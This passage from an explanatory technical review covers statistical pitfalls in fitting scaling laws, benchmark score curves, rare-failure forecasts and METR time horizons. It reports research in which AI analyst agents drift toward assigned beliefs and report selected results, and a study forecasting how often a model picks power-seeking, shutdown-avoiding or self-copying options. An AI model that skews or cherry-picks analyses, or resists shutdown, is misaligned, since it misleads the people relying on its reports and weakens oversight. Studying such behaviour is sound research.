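In the example, 18 pairs of fits differ only in how they count N. The analyst measures the gap within each pair, preferably in the logarithm of the ratio, and averages the gaps. Using the largest gap instead reveals choices that are usually harmless but matter in rare combinations. Many researchers fit a regression to the results and read off its coefficients, but Rewolinski and colleagues show that this can mislead when the regression fits poorly. A simple regression would miss interactions like the one in the refits above, where freeing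 the exponents mattered on two sets of runs but not on the third.

The share of fits that support a conclusion depends on which alternatives the analyst listed, so it is not the probability that the conclusion is true. Three nearly identical formulas, for example, would count three times. All the fits also use the same training runs, so they can agree and still be wrong. A warmup that is too long for small models would distort every fit.

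### Fixing the choices first

An analyst who picks a fit after seeing the results can drift towards the expected answer without intending to. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, observed this in AI agents, whose every attempt they could record. They gave agents opposing beliefs on questions such as whether immigration lowers support for the welfare state, and had them analyse the same data. Each agent ran ten rounds of ten analyses, then chose one to report. In the first round the two sides got almost the same results. The gap grew as agents used earlier results to decide what to try next, and grew again when they chose what to report. The gap appeared even when the researchers shuffled the immigration data to remove any real effect. AI reviewers still found no major error in 86 per cent of the reports.

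On the immigration question, Miao and colleagues collected 4,392 analyses that passed review, for about $100. The middle 95 per cent of the estimates spanned a range 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis. The ratio will be different for scaling laws, but the gap has the same cause, which is that an ordinary confidence interval is calculated with the analyst's choices held fixed.

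Analysts can agree beforehand on what to estimate and still reach different conclusions. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) specified in advance what AI analysts should estimate in about 5,000 runs on three datasets. On one dataset, even the runs that passed an audit gave different directions for the effect. Unlike Miao and colleagues, they found that telling analysts what to expect made only a modest difference. Instructions to look for supporting evidence mattered much more. Under the strongest of these, the share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher than under the most sceptical instruction.

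Analysts fitting scaling laws expect a ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, so one whose first fit gives 6 may look for faulty runs that they might not have looked for if it had given 20. There are good reasons to exclude the five unusual Chinchilla runs, but an exclusion rule is more convincing if the analyst wrote it down before seeing how it changed the ratio.

Registering one analysis in advance, as Marin did with its forecast, prevents this kind of selection. But *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) points out that a single registered analysis tests only one combination of choices, so it cannot show how much the other choices matter. It is better to register the whole set of analyses by listing the options for each choice, the rule for excluding runs, and the quantity and compute budget to report. If an unforeseen problem later appears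 in the data, the analyst can add more fits and label them as later additions.

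## Predicting test scores and failure rates from scale

Users and safety teams care less about a model's loss than about its behaviour, such as how many test questions it will answer correctly or how often it will give a harmful answer. These rates are harder to fit than loss, which falls steadily over many orders of magnitude of compute. A test score stays at the level of guessing until models can solve some of the questions, then rises and levels off. The plateau may be below 100 per cent if the test contains ambiguous questions or errors in its answer key.

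### Floor, midpoint and ceiling

A common S-shaped curve for a score R against training compute C is

R(C) = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^s)

R₀ is the floor, R_max is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the score is halfway between the two, and s is the steepness. Curves of success against task length have a similar shape.

Far below the midpoint, the formula is approximately R₀ + (R_max − R₀)·(C/C_mid)^s. Small runs therefore determine the floor and the steepness, but a higher ceiling can offset a later midpoint. With a floor of zero and s = 1.7, a ceiling of 60 per cent and a midpoint at 1,000 units of compute give a score of 6.9 per cent at 300 units, while a ceiling of 90 per cent and a midpoint at 1,270 units give 7.1 per cent. On a test of 1,000 questions, the sampling error at these scores is about 0.8 percentage points, so runs of up to 300 units could hardly separate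 two curves whose ceilings differ by 30 percentage points.

Near the midpoint, the curve is almost a straight line in log C, with slope s(R_max − R₀)/4. Runs in this range determine the product of the steepness s and the total gain R_max − R₀, but not either one separately. The ceiling R_max can be estimated only from runs well above the midpoint, where the curve bends.

Scores are also noisy. Guessing on a thousand four-option questions gives a score with a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. For *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained billion-parameter models several times on the same data with different random seeds. On most tests, the standard deviation of scores across seeds was as high as 2 points for some datasets. Accuracy also hides gradual progress, because a question counts as correct only when the right answer has the highest probability, and that probability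 can rise a long way before the score changes.

### From compute to loss to score

Many teams avoid fitting scores to compute directly. They first predict loss from compute, then predict the score from loss. Magnusson and colleagues used

L = A/C^α + E

score = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

where L is the loss on the test's correct answers, b is the floor, a is the height of the rise, and k and L₀ set its steepness and midpoint. They fitted the loss formula only to finished runs, to avoid unfinished learning-rate decays, but could use every checkpoint for the score formula.

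The method assumes that models with the same loss have similar abilities. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review, reports that this holds across model sizes, architectures and training settings, but only when the models share the same pretraining data.

Errors compound because the score formula takes a predicted loss as its input. An error of δ in the loss changes the predicted score by up to a·k·δ/4. With a = 0.7 and k = 5, a loss error of 0.05 moves the score by 4.4 points at the steepest part of the curve and by almost nothing near the ceiling. The score formula also adds its own error, because a larger model usually has a lower loss than any model in the fit, so the formula has to extrapolate.

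### Fitting the score directly

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skip the loss. They rescale the score so that guessing is 0 and perfection is 1, call the result Q, and fit

−log Q = A/C^α

This formula has only two fitted parameters. For multiple-choice tests, Krajewski and colleagues estimate the floor separately from ten very small models and fix the ceiling at 1. The formula also determines much of the curve's shape. When plotted against log C, Q always rises most steeply at 1/e, or about 37 per cent of the way from guessing to a perfect score.

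They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens and tested them on 12 benchmarks. They fitted the law to runs of 3 × 10¹⁸ to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP at 20 tokens per parameter, excluding scores less than 5 points above chance. For models with up to 6.7 times as much compute, the predictions missed by 2.0 points on average. The largest miss was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, the mathematics test whose scores were also hard to predict for the largest Delphi model.

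In a separate comparison, the direct law also did better than two versions of the two-step method:

| Method | Average error, points | Average relative error | R² on the fitted runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, two parameters | 1.5 | 2.0% | 0.986 |
| Direct, six parameters | 2.0 | 2.7% | 0.993 |
| Two-step, straight line from loss to score | 4.4 | 6.7% | 0.943 |
| Two-step, logistic curve from loss to score | 4.7 | 6.4% | 0.974 |

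Krajewski and colleagues attribute the two-step fits' worse extrapolation to errors compounding across the steps, and write that these fits often match the training runs better than the direct laws do. On average, however, both two-step versions fitted the training runs less well, so some of their extrapolation error may come from a poor fit rather than from compounding.

Krajewski and colleagues also tried estimating the ceiling. It stayed at 100 per cent for seven benchmarks and fell to a plausible 90 to 95 per cent for three. For WebQS, a set of factual questions on which the large models scored only about 22 per cent, the fitted ceiling was 51 per cent, which they consider unlikely to be correct. Yet the prediction error on WebQS fell from 7.3 to 1.3 per cent. Part of that gain may come from a change of fitting method, since the error on one coding benchmark halved while its ceiling stayed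 at 100 per cent. The short extrapolation on WebQS was still accurate despite the implausible ceiling.

Magnusson and colleagues got the opposite result when they compared direct and two-step fits. Their two-step method, the compute-based law, missed its billion-parameter targets by 6.5 per cent, while their direct fits missed by about 43 per cent. The studies probably disagree because they used different direct formulas. Magnusson and colleagues substituted the loss law into the logistic curve, which gives seven fitted parameters. Four of them, k, A, E and L₀, affect the score only through the two combinations kA and k(E − L₀), so they are not structurally identifiable. This redundancy doesn't change the best possible predictions, but it makes them harder to find, and the formula's floor and ceiling must also be fitted. The two-parameter law avoids these problems by making stronger assumptions.

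### Choosing between datasets

Magnusson and colleagues also asked whether scaling laws help predict which of two text collections will produce the better large model. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on 25 collections with three random seeds each. The smaller models' second and third runs stopped early. For every pair of collections, they checked whether the smaller models' results correctly predicted which collection gave the better billion-parameter model, judged by average score on ten multiple-choice tests.

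The simplest method trains one small model on each data collection and assumes that the ranking will be the same for the larger target model. With 150-million-parameter models, which take about 2 per cent of the target's compute, this method was correct about 80 per cent of the time. None of eight scaling-law variants was correct more often for the same compute.

This is consistent with the 6.5 per cent error. Two collections may differ by only a point or two, so separate errors of about 3 points in their forecasts can easily reverse their predicted order. Comparing two small models of the same size avoids extrapolation. This method fails when one collection starts behind and overtakes the other at a larger scale, but its success rate suggests that such reversals were fairly uncommon in this experiment. The experiment covered only one ratio of tokens to parameters and models of up to a billion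 parameters, so scaling laws may be more useful over a longer extrapolation.

Changing the measurement helped more than changing the formula. On two coding tests, the small models' accuracy was almost useless for choosing a collection of training data. When Magnusson and colleagues instead used the probability that the small models gave to correct answers, they chose correctly about 80 per cent of the time. The new measurement did not help on two mathematics tests.

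### How often scores follow a regular curve

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. On 18 of them (39 per cent), the score followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear curve, or had no trend.

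The 39 per cent figure depends on which tasks are included and what counts as regular. Lourie and colleagues classed sudden rises as irregular even where an S-shaped curve described them better, because such curves are hard to extrapolate from their lower end. Krajewski and colleagues studied 12 popular benchmarks, used an S-shaped formula and excluded scores close to those expected from guessing. Their success shows that some scores can be predicted under these conditions, but not that scores on a new test can be.

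The experimental set-up can also change how test scores appear to vary with loss. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appeared in two studies. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in the other, which used a different number of answer options. On the reading test BoolQ, one study showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. On a conversational question-answering test, measuring loss on computer code instead of web text reversed which of two training datasets appeared better at a given loss.

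### A ceiling that carries the conclusion

After pretraining, developers often use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens the behaviour that led to correct answers. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) fitted the four-parameter S-curve to this kind of training in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They measured the average success rate on 1,000 held-out mathematics problems, with 16 attempts at each. When comparing training recipes, they generally preferred the one with the higher fitted ceiling, R_max, even if it learned more slowly at first, so their main conclusions depend on the estimate of R_max.

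Khatri and colleagues fitted an S-curve to the first half of their longest run, of 100,000 GPU-hours, and accurately predicted the rest. The S-curve gave a ceiling of 64.5 per cent. A power law with a ceiling, R_max − D/C^s, gave 100 per cent when fitted from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours and 74 per cent when the fit started at 5,000. Khatri and colleagues note that the two formulas become the same at high compute. The power law goes wrong because earlier data don't follow its late-stage shape, whereas the S-curve can fit them.

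The data determine this ceiling well because the half of the run used for fitting already contains most of the curve's bend. With the published midpoint of 10,909 GPU-hours and steepness of 1.70, the model had made 93 per cent of its total gain by 50,000 hours and would reach 98 per cent by 100,000. The successful forecast therefore covered a rise of at most 3 percentage points. It supports the ceiling but provides little evidence about forecasts made early in a run.

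Many of the recipe comparisons used only 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, and most fits left out the first 1,500. Over this range, the curve for the final recipe in its standard form rises from roughly 27 to 70 per cent of its total gain. It is nearly straight there, which makes the ceiling hard to separate from the steepness. In an early comparison, more precise arithmetic in the last layer raised the fitted ceiling from 52 to 61 per cent, but removing it from the combined recipe made little difference in later runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues explain that the other improvements can make it redundant, and they found a benefit in a larger model. Poorly determined ceilings in the shorter runs could also have contributed to the discrepancy.

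The error margin of 2 points comes from three repeated runs of one stable recipe, so it may be too small for short or unstable runs. The search also covered only ceilings between 45 and 80 per cent. This range did not affect the estimate of 64.5 per cent, but if a short run were compatible with a much higher ceiling, the range would hide that.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared the S-curve with a straight line in log C, which has no ceiling. Both fitted the data with an average R² above 0.99. Performance usually levelled off only late in training, beyond the compute that most such runs use. Extrapolations to twice the compute were reliable in mathematics but varied more in coding and planning.

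Even a well-determined ceiling applies only to one model, dataset and recipe, so it is not an upper limit on what further training could achieve. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, allowing longer answers raised the ceiling from 61 to 64.5 per cent, and a larger model reached 71 per cent.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A safety test may use a thousand queries, while a deployed model answers billions. A failure that never appears in the test can still occur in use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate this risk from the probability p that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour. This probability can be measurable even when the model's usual answer is harmless. Their method works as follows:

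1. Estimate p for every query in the test and convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
2. Take the ten highest scores and, for each, record the share of queries that score at least as high.
3. Fit a straight line, ln(share) = aψ + b.
4. Set the share to 1/n to predict the highest score among n queries, and convert it back to a probability.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the tenth-highest p is one in a million and the highest is one in 10,000. Between the top 1 in 100 queries and the top 1 in 1,000, −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. On the fitted line, −ln p for the worst query falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, reaching 4.1 at 100,000 queries. That query would succeed about 1.7 per cent of the time. The line has the same mathematical form as Krajewski's law, with the number of queries in place of compute.

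If the tail has the assumed shape, even an efficient estimate of the slope from ten points has a typical error of about a third. In the example, changing the slope by that much while keeping the highest observed point fixed gives results from 0.5 to 4.4 per cent.

Jones and colleagues used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast results for 10,000 to 90,000 queries. When they predicted the highest probability of one specific harmful answer, the typical error was a factor of about 50, falling from about 105 with 100 test queries to 22 with 1,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72 per cent of the time, so some of the remaining misses must have been very large. They were too low 34 per cent of the time, which is more dangerous than being too high.

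An alternative method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, produced forecasts that were typically off by a factor of about 250 and were too low 72 per cent of the time. Ordinary queries largely determine that fit, but the forecast depends on the most extreme ones.

Forecasts of larger probabilities were more accurate. In one experiment, Jones and colleagues gave a model different background instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. They forecast its highest probability of choosing the misaligned option, with an average error of 0.05. The average error was 0.14 when no test prompt had produced a probability above one half, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. The questions were synthetic, and a model's answers to them may not match its behaviour in open-ended work.

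The straight line depends on an assumption about the tail of the score distribution. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many random draws approaches one of three types of distribution, and Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, whose tail shrinks exponentially. The line would underestimate the worst query's score if the scores had a heavier tail, and would eventually overestimate it if they had an upper limit. Jones and colleagues justify their choice partly by analogy with scaling laws for loss, but the ten highest scores in a small test may not yet show the tail's true shape. Their longest forecasts covered about three orders of magnitude, whereas going from a thousand to a billion queries spans six.

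The method also assumes that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues suggest building the test from past usage or a small trial release, and updating the forecast as real queries arrive. This works less well against attackers who adapt to the model's refusals, because their new queries may be much more likely to succeed than any in the test.

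## Fitting success curves to task results

The time horizon, the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time, is the best-known number from a fitted success curve. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, introduced it in 2025 to express a system's ability in human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the number measures how hard the tasks are, and that the system usually finishes them several times faster than a person.

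### From passes and failures to a horizon

In January 2026, METR expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks, which fall into about 80 families of similar tasks. The tasks cover software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and take people from one second to almost 30 hours. For most tasks, METR hired skilled people, timed their attempts and took the geometric mean of the successful times. It relies on estimates for the rest, including 26 of the 31 tasks that last eight hours or more.

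Each AI system attempts each task several times, and every attempt counts as a pass or a failure. METR then fits the curve

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

With natural logarithms, this is the earlier formula 1/(1 + (t/h)^s) for a task of length t and a system with horizon h, with the steepness s now written as β. (This β has nothing to do with the data exponent in a scaling law.)

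The fit finds the h and β that make a system's results most probable. In practice, it maximises the sum over all tasks of

w·[S·ln P + (1 − S)·ln(1 − P)]

where S is the share of attempts that passed and w is a weight. The weight is one over the square root of the number of tasks in the family, so a family of 16 similar tasks has as much influence as four unrelated ones. METR fits each system separately.

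To calculate the confidence interval, METR randomly samples task families, then tasks within those families, then attempts at each task, and refits the curve. Whole families drop out or appear twice, so the interval mainly reflects which tasks happen to be in the collection. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes on the enlarged collection, with a 95 per cent interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to just over 12 hours.

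The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. At 80 per cent success, (t/h)^β must equal 1/4, so

80% horizon = h·(1/4)^(1/β)

If h is 12 hours, the 80 per cent horizon is 3 hours at β = 1 but only about 1.2 hours at β = 0.6. The 20 per cent horizon is as far above h on a logarithmic scale as the 80 per cent horizon is below it, at 48 hours for β = 1 and about 121 hours for β = 0.6. METR has no tasks that long, so the formula alone determines this part of the curve.

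Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main authors, warned in an article for METR that the 80 per cent horizon is not an independent measurement. Because the curve has only two fitted parameters, better results on hard tasks can flatten it and lower the 80 per cent horizon. Higher success rates depend even more on the slope, β. For a system with a 50 per cent horizon of 12 hours, the formula gives a 99 per cent horizon of 7 minutes if β = 1 and 20 seconds if β = 0.6. Kwa estimates that measuring the 99 per cent horizon properly would take about 300 very diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1 per cent of them faulty.

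### Why the slope matters most for the strongest systems

Suppose the data show clearly that a system passes three-quarters of two-hour tasks, but include few longer tasks. The horizon is then 2 × 3^(1/β) hours, which is 6 hours at β = 1 and 12.5 hours at β = 0.6. Only results on longer tasks can distinguish these two curves. If a system passes most of the tasks in the collection, the collection has few long tasks that it often fails, so h and β become hard to identify separately.

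This made a mistake in METR's own fit more serious for its newest results. Alexander Barry described the mistake in a March 2026 analysis for METR. The program had maximised ten times the log-likelihood minus β². Analysts often subtract such a penalty, a practice called regularisation, to prevent extreme estimates, but here it made every curve too flat. It lengthened the 50 per cent horizons of strong systems, shortened those of weak ones, and generally lowered the 80 per cent horizons. When METR removed the penalty's effect, the 50 per cent horizons of recent systems fell by up to 20 per cent.

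Failures on very short tasks also flatten the curve. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on tasks far shorter than the horizon, yet AI systems occasionally fail them, and each failure adds a lot to the misfit (the negative log-likelihood). If a system passes nine attempts out of ten, the misfit is 6.9 for a curve that predicts 99.9 per cent success and 3.3 for one that predicts 90 per cent. Minimising the misfit therefore gives a shallower slope, which also changes the curve's predictions for long tasks.

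Barry tested this on Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon of any system METR had measured. Counting every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success lowered its 50 per cent horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. Its 80 per cent horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. The same change had no substantial effect on the 50 per cent horizon of any other system.

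### Other curves, other tasks, other clocks

Barry then fitted several alternatives. One multiplied the logistic curve by 0.995, so that even trivial tasks had some chance of failure. Others used curves with thicker tails, minimised squared errors to reduce the influence of surprising failures, or smoothed the observed success rates without assuming a formula. Reasonable choices changed the 50 per cent horizon of Opus 4.6 by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80 per cent horizon by a factor of 2. The horizons of most other systems changed less.

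To compare the curves, Barry left out one task family at a time, refitted each curve and predicted the results on the missing family. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all AI systems predicted best. The more strongly Barry pulled each system's slope towards the average, the better the predictions became, until all the slopes were equal. Estimating a separate slope for every system therefore seems to add more noise than information. Several other curves predicted about equally well, so this test does not show which of their horizons is right.

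The table shows how some of these choices affect Opus 4.6. The figures marked "about" follow from percentage changes in Barry's results.

| Analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's corrected curve | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min |
| One slope shared by all systems | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 35 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | about 50 min |
| Correction for noisy task lengths | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
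| Private tasks, correction for noise | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min |
| Private tasks, correction for noise, shared slope | 5 h 36 min | 1 h 3 min |

About 15 per cent of the tasks are public, so a developer may have trained on them. Leaving them out changes the 50 per cent horizon by no more than 10 per cent for most systems, but lowers Opus 4.6's by 40 per cent. Almost all of that fall comes from a few machine-learning research tasks, including one that Opus 4.5 failed on every attempt and Opus 4.6 passed on every attempt. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 does well on this type of optimisation problem elsewhere, so Barry suspects that the scores are genuine. If so, the fall mostly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate near the top of the range.

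The recorded task lengths are uncertain too. Barry estimates that 80 per cent of individual human times lie within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80 per cent of the researchers' estimates within a factor of 4. The longest recorded lengths are probably too long on average, because tasks recorded as longer than they are are more likely to end up at the top of the list. This makes the horizon of a system that passes them look longer than it is. Capping all lengths at eight hours lowered recent 50 per cent horizons by 10 to 15 per cent.

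A method called SIMEX gives a larger correction. Barry added increasing amounts of random noise to the task lengths, measured how the fitted horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. Doubling the noise variance lengthened Opus 4.6's horizon by about 56 per cent on average, which implies a correction of 36 per cent. Individual simulations at that noise level ranged from no change to an increase of 150 per cent, and Barry could not rule out any true correction between zero and 60 per cent. The shared-slope curve needed a correction of only 6 per cent, perhaps because it has no separate slope for the noise to distort.

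Most of these changes shorten the longest horizons, but counting failed human attempts lengthens horizons. METR ignores these attempts because, Kwa explains, people often failed for irrelevant reasons. If a failed attempt of six hours instead counts as evidence that the task takes longer than six hours, the recorded task lengths increase. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that this raised AI horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error in human times as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time hardly changed, because multiplying every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the rate of growth.

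### Whether the task sample matters more

Barry considers the selection of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, ahead of any choice of analysis. Intervals from resampling tasks often span a factor of two in each direction, and most alternative analyses give estimates inside them. METR's revision of its task collection supports this view. When METR moved to the 228 tasks, the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, from 138 to 214 minutes, while the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, just outside its previous interval. A change of testing software explains only a small part of these shifts.

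Staying inside a wide interval is limited reassurance, though. Random error could go in either direction, whereas most of Barry's alternatives lower the 50 per cent horizons of the strongest systems. In comparisons between systems, part of the sampling error cancels because they all attempt largely the same tasks, and Kwa notes that the error bars there are somewhat smaller. An error in the slope cancels less well, since it can lengthen the newest system's horizon and leave an older system's almost unchanged.

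Resampling also cannot account for tasks that are not in the collection. When METR applied the same method to visual computer use, it found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. Resampling cannot add tasks longer than 30 hours either. In May 2026, when METR published an early result for Claude Mythos Preview, it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were also becoming harder to measure.

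### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

All the logistic versions assume that each doubling of task length makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems. They started from the shared-slope curve, which can be written as

log-odds of success = a − b·log t

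where a is the system's ability and b is the slope that all systems share. Their first model replaces log t with f(log t), where f is a spline, a smooth curve made of joined polynomial pieces. They require f to rise with task length but let the data determine its shape. Barry had also tried splines without much success, probably because each AI system had its own. Nguyen and Fithian fit one f to all 26 systems, which gives them far more data for estimating its shape.

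Their second model comes from item-response theory, a set of statistical methods developed for educational tests. These methods estimate each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty from the same table of results. In this model, each task's difficulty equals f(log t) plus one deviation for its family and another for the task itself, so two tasks of equal length can differ in difficulty, as they clearly do in practice. According to METR, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

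The second model also accounts for the similarity between repeated attempts at the same task. If attempts were independent, the baseline curve would predict that a system passes all its attempts at a task or fails them all in about 60 per cent of cases. In METR's data, this happens in 83 per cent of cases. Eight attempts at one task therefore provide much less information than one attempt at each of eight different tasks, and the model gives them less weight.

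The estimated f rises almost linearly with the logarithm of task length, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. So for AI systems, METR's half-hour tasks are only slightly harder than its two-minute ones. Raising a system's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes takes a much smaller improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The flat stretch also makes horizons within it imprecise. An AI system's horizon is the task length at which f reaches the level the system can handle. If f rises only a quarter as steeply there as elsewhere, an error in estimating the system's ability that would normally change the horizon by 20 per cent changes it by a factor of two. Two systems with horizons of 4 and 15 minutes can then have almost the same success rates at every task length.

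Nguyen and Fithian tested the models by dividing the task families into five groups and predicting each group from a fit to the other four. They used four measures of error, each with three ways of weighting the tasks. Two of the measures depend only on the estimated horizons. The measure for the 50 per cent horizon counts failures on tasks shorter than the horizon and successes on longer ones. Both new models had lower average error than the shared-slope curve on all 12 combinations of measure and weighting, and the shared-slope curve did better than METR's original on 11.

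Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 period. Some of the new estimates fall outside METR's 95 per cent intervals, so the choice of curve can shift an estimate by more than the sampling error. For most individual systems the improvement can't be distinguished from zero, and only the pooled results give good evidence of it. For the strongest systems, the new curves nearly match the shared-slope curve, so they do little to reduce the uncertainty about the newest systems' horizons.

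Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that METR overstates 80 per cent horizons about tenfold because it ignores differences in difficulty between tasks of equal length. But METR fits its curve to success rates across both easy and hard tasks, so the hard ones already lower it. The second model, from Nguyen and Fithian, includes these differences explicitly and averages over them, and its curves for the strongest systems hardly change. A tenfold overstatement therefore looks unlikely for a horizon based on average success rates. Moss's figure may instead describe a horizon that allows for unusually hard tasks.

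### Scales with no natural zero or unit

Abilities and difficulties are not structurally identifiable on their own. A system's predicted success depends on the difference between its ability and the task's difficulty, so adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction. Doubling them all and halving the slope also leaves the predictions the same. The analyst must therefore set the scale's zero and unit by convention.

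Nguyen and Fithian do this by setting f equal to the logarithm of human time for the shortest and longest tasks. A different convention would change the numbers for ability and difficulty but not the horizons. They describe the time horizon as a way of anchoring ability to something outside the test, in three steps:

1. Estimate the systems' abilities and the tasks' difficulties from the test results.
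2. Fit a curve that converts human time into difficulty.
3. For each system, find the human time at which the predicted difficulty gives an even chance of success.

The result is in minutes or hours, which are easy to understand, but its accuracy depends on the conversion curve in the second step. When Nguyen and Fithian skipped the conversion and rescaled their estimated abilities to match the logarithms of METR's published horizons, the two agreed with an R² of 0.996. The rescaled abilities matched METR's figures more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons did. METR's chart therefore ranks and spaces the systems much as a pure ability scale would, even where the conversion into minutes is doubtful. Nobody has measured the conversion beyond 30 hours, and new, longer tasks could be unusually similar in difficulty or unusually different.

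Even after the zero and unit of an ability scale are fixed, its spacing depends on how the formula is written. The expression σ(β(log h − log t)) measures ability as log h, while 1/(1 + (t/h)^β) measures it as h, and both give identical predictions. A steady rise on the first scale is exponential growth on the second. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no existing measure of AI capability has units that always represent the same improvement, the way a degree Celsius always represents the same change in temperature. Whether progress looks exponential or seems to be slowing therefore depends partly on the chosen scale.

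### Joining many benchmarks into one index

The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the same statistical idea without human times. In the paper behind it, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out to compare systems that had never taken the same test. Old benchmarks become too easy for new systems and new ones are too hard for old systems, so a single test rarely covers more than a few years. Their formula is

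score = σ(s(C − D))

where C is the AI system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and s is the benchmark's slope. A system scores 50 per cent when its capability equals the difficulty. They fitted all the values at once to 1,324 scores from 179 systems on 38 benchmarks. That is only about a fifth of all possible pairs, but the benchmarks overlap enough to link the systems into one scale. They left out any system with three or fewer scores.

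The slope affects how finely a benchmark separates systems. Epoch AI's current *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty. To go from 20 to 80 per cent, a system needs about 13 more index points on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, and about 35 more on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08.

Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older language benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The current version instead makes the difficulties add up to zero and the slopes multiply to one during the fit, and afterwards stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. If C_S and C_G are the raw capabilities of these two systems, a system with raw capability C has an index of

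130 + 20·(C − C_S)/(C_G − C_S)

The scale fixes both anchors, so they have no uncertainty, and any other system's interval describes its position relative to them. A system twice as far above Claude 3.5 Sonnet as GPT-5 is would score 170. If new data then widened the estimated gap between the anchors by 5 per cent, GPT-5 would stay at 150, but the stronger system would drop to about 168 even with no new results of its own. Epoch AI's *FAQ* confirms that scores can shift this way as data accumulate. At the index's launch, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon, so a 2-point shift would have meant a change of about a third.

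The conversion to time horizons is another fitted curve. Ho and colleagues fitted a line between capability on their original scale (C) and the logarithm of METR's horizon, using about 60 per cent of the systems with both measurements. On the remaining systems, the line had an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for lines based on a single benchmark. Their formula, exp(3.69C − 4.58) minutes, gives about 3 hours for GPT-5, compared with METR's estimate at the time of 2.3 hours. An error of 0.1 in C changes the result by 45 per cent.

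New benchmarks have the same problem as long tasks. When nearly every system scores close to zero, the scores lie on the flat part of the curve and barely constrain the estimate of a benchmark's difficulty. Ho and colleagues think their fit overestimates the difficulty of the hardest benchmarks. A single capability number also hides specialisation. Claude models did better than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which requires understanding images.

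An index therefore depends on the mix of benchmarks used to fit it, much as a time horizon depends on METR's tasks. METR gives less weight to each task in a large family, but Ho and colleagues used only the average score on each benchmark, so splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight in the fit.

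## Fitting a trend over time

To estimate how fast horizons grow, METR plots the logarithm of each frontier system's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line by least squares. With logarithms to base 2, the slope is the number of doublings per day:

b = Σ(d − d̄)·log₂ h / Σ(d − d̄)²

Here d is a system's release date, d̄ is the average release date, and the doubling time is 1/b. The horizon estimates do not use release dates, so the method does not push the points towards a line. Nguyen and Fithian dispute how METR converts test results into horizons, but they do not challenge the exponential growth.

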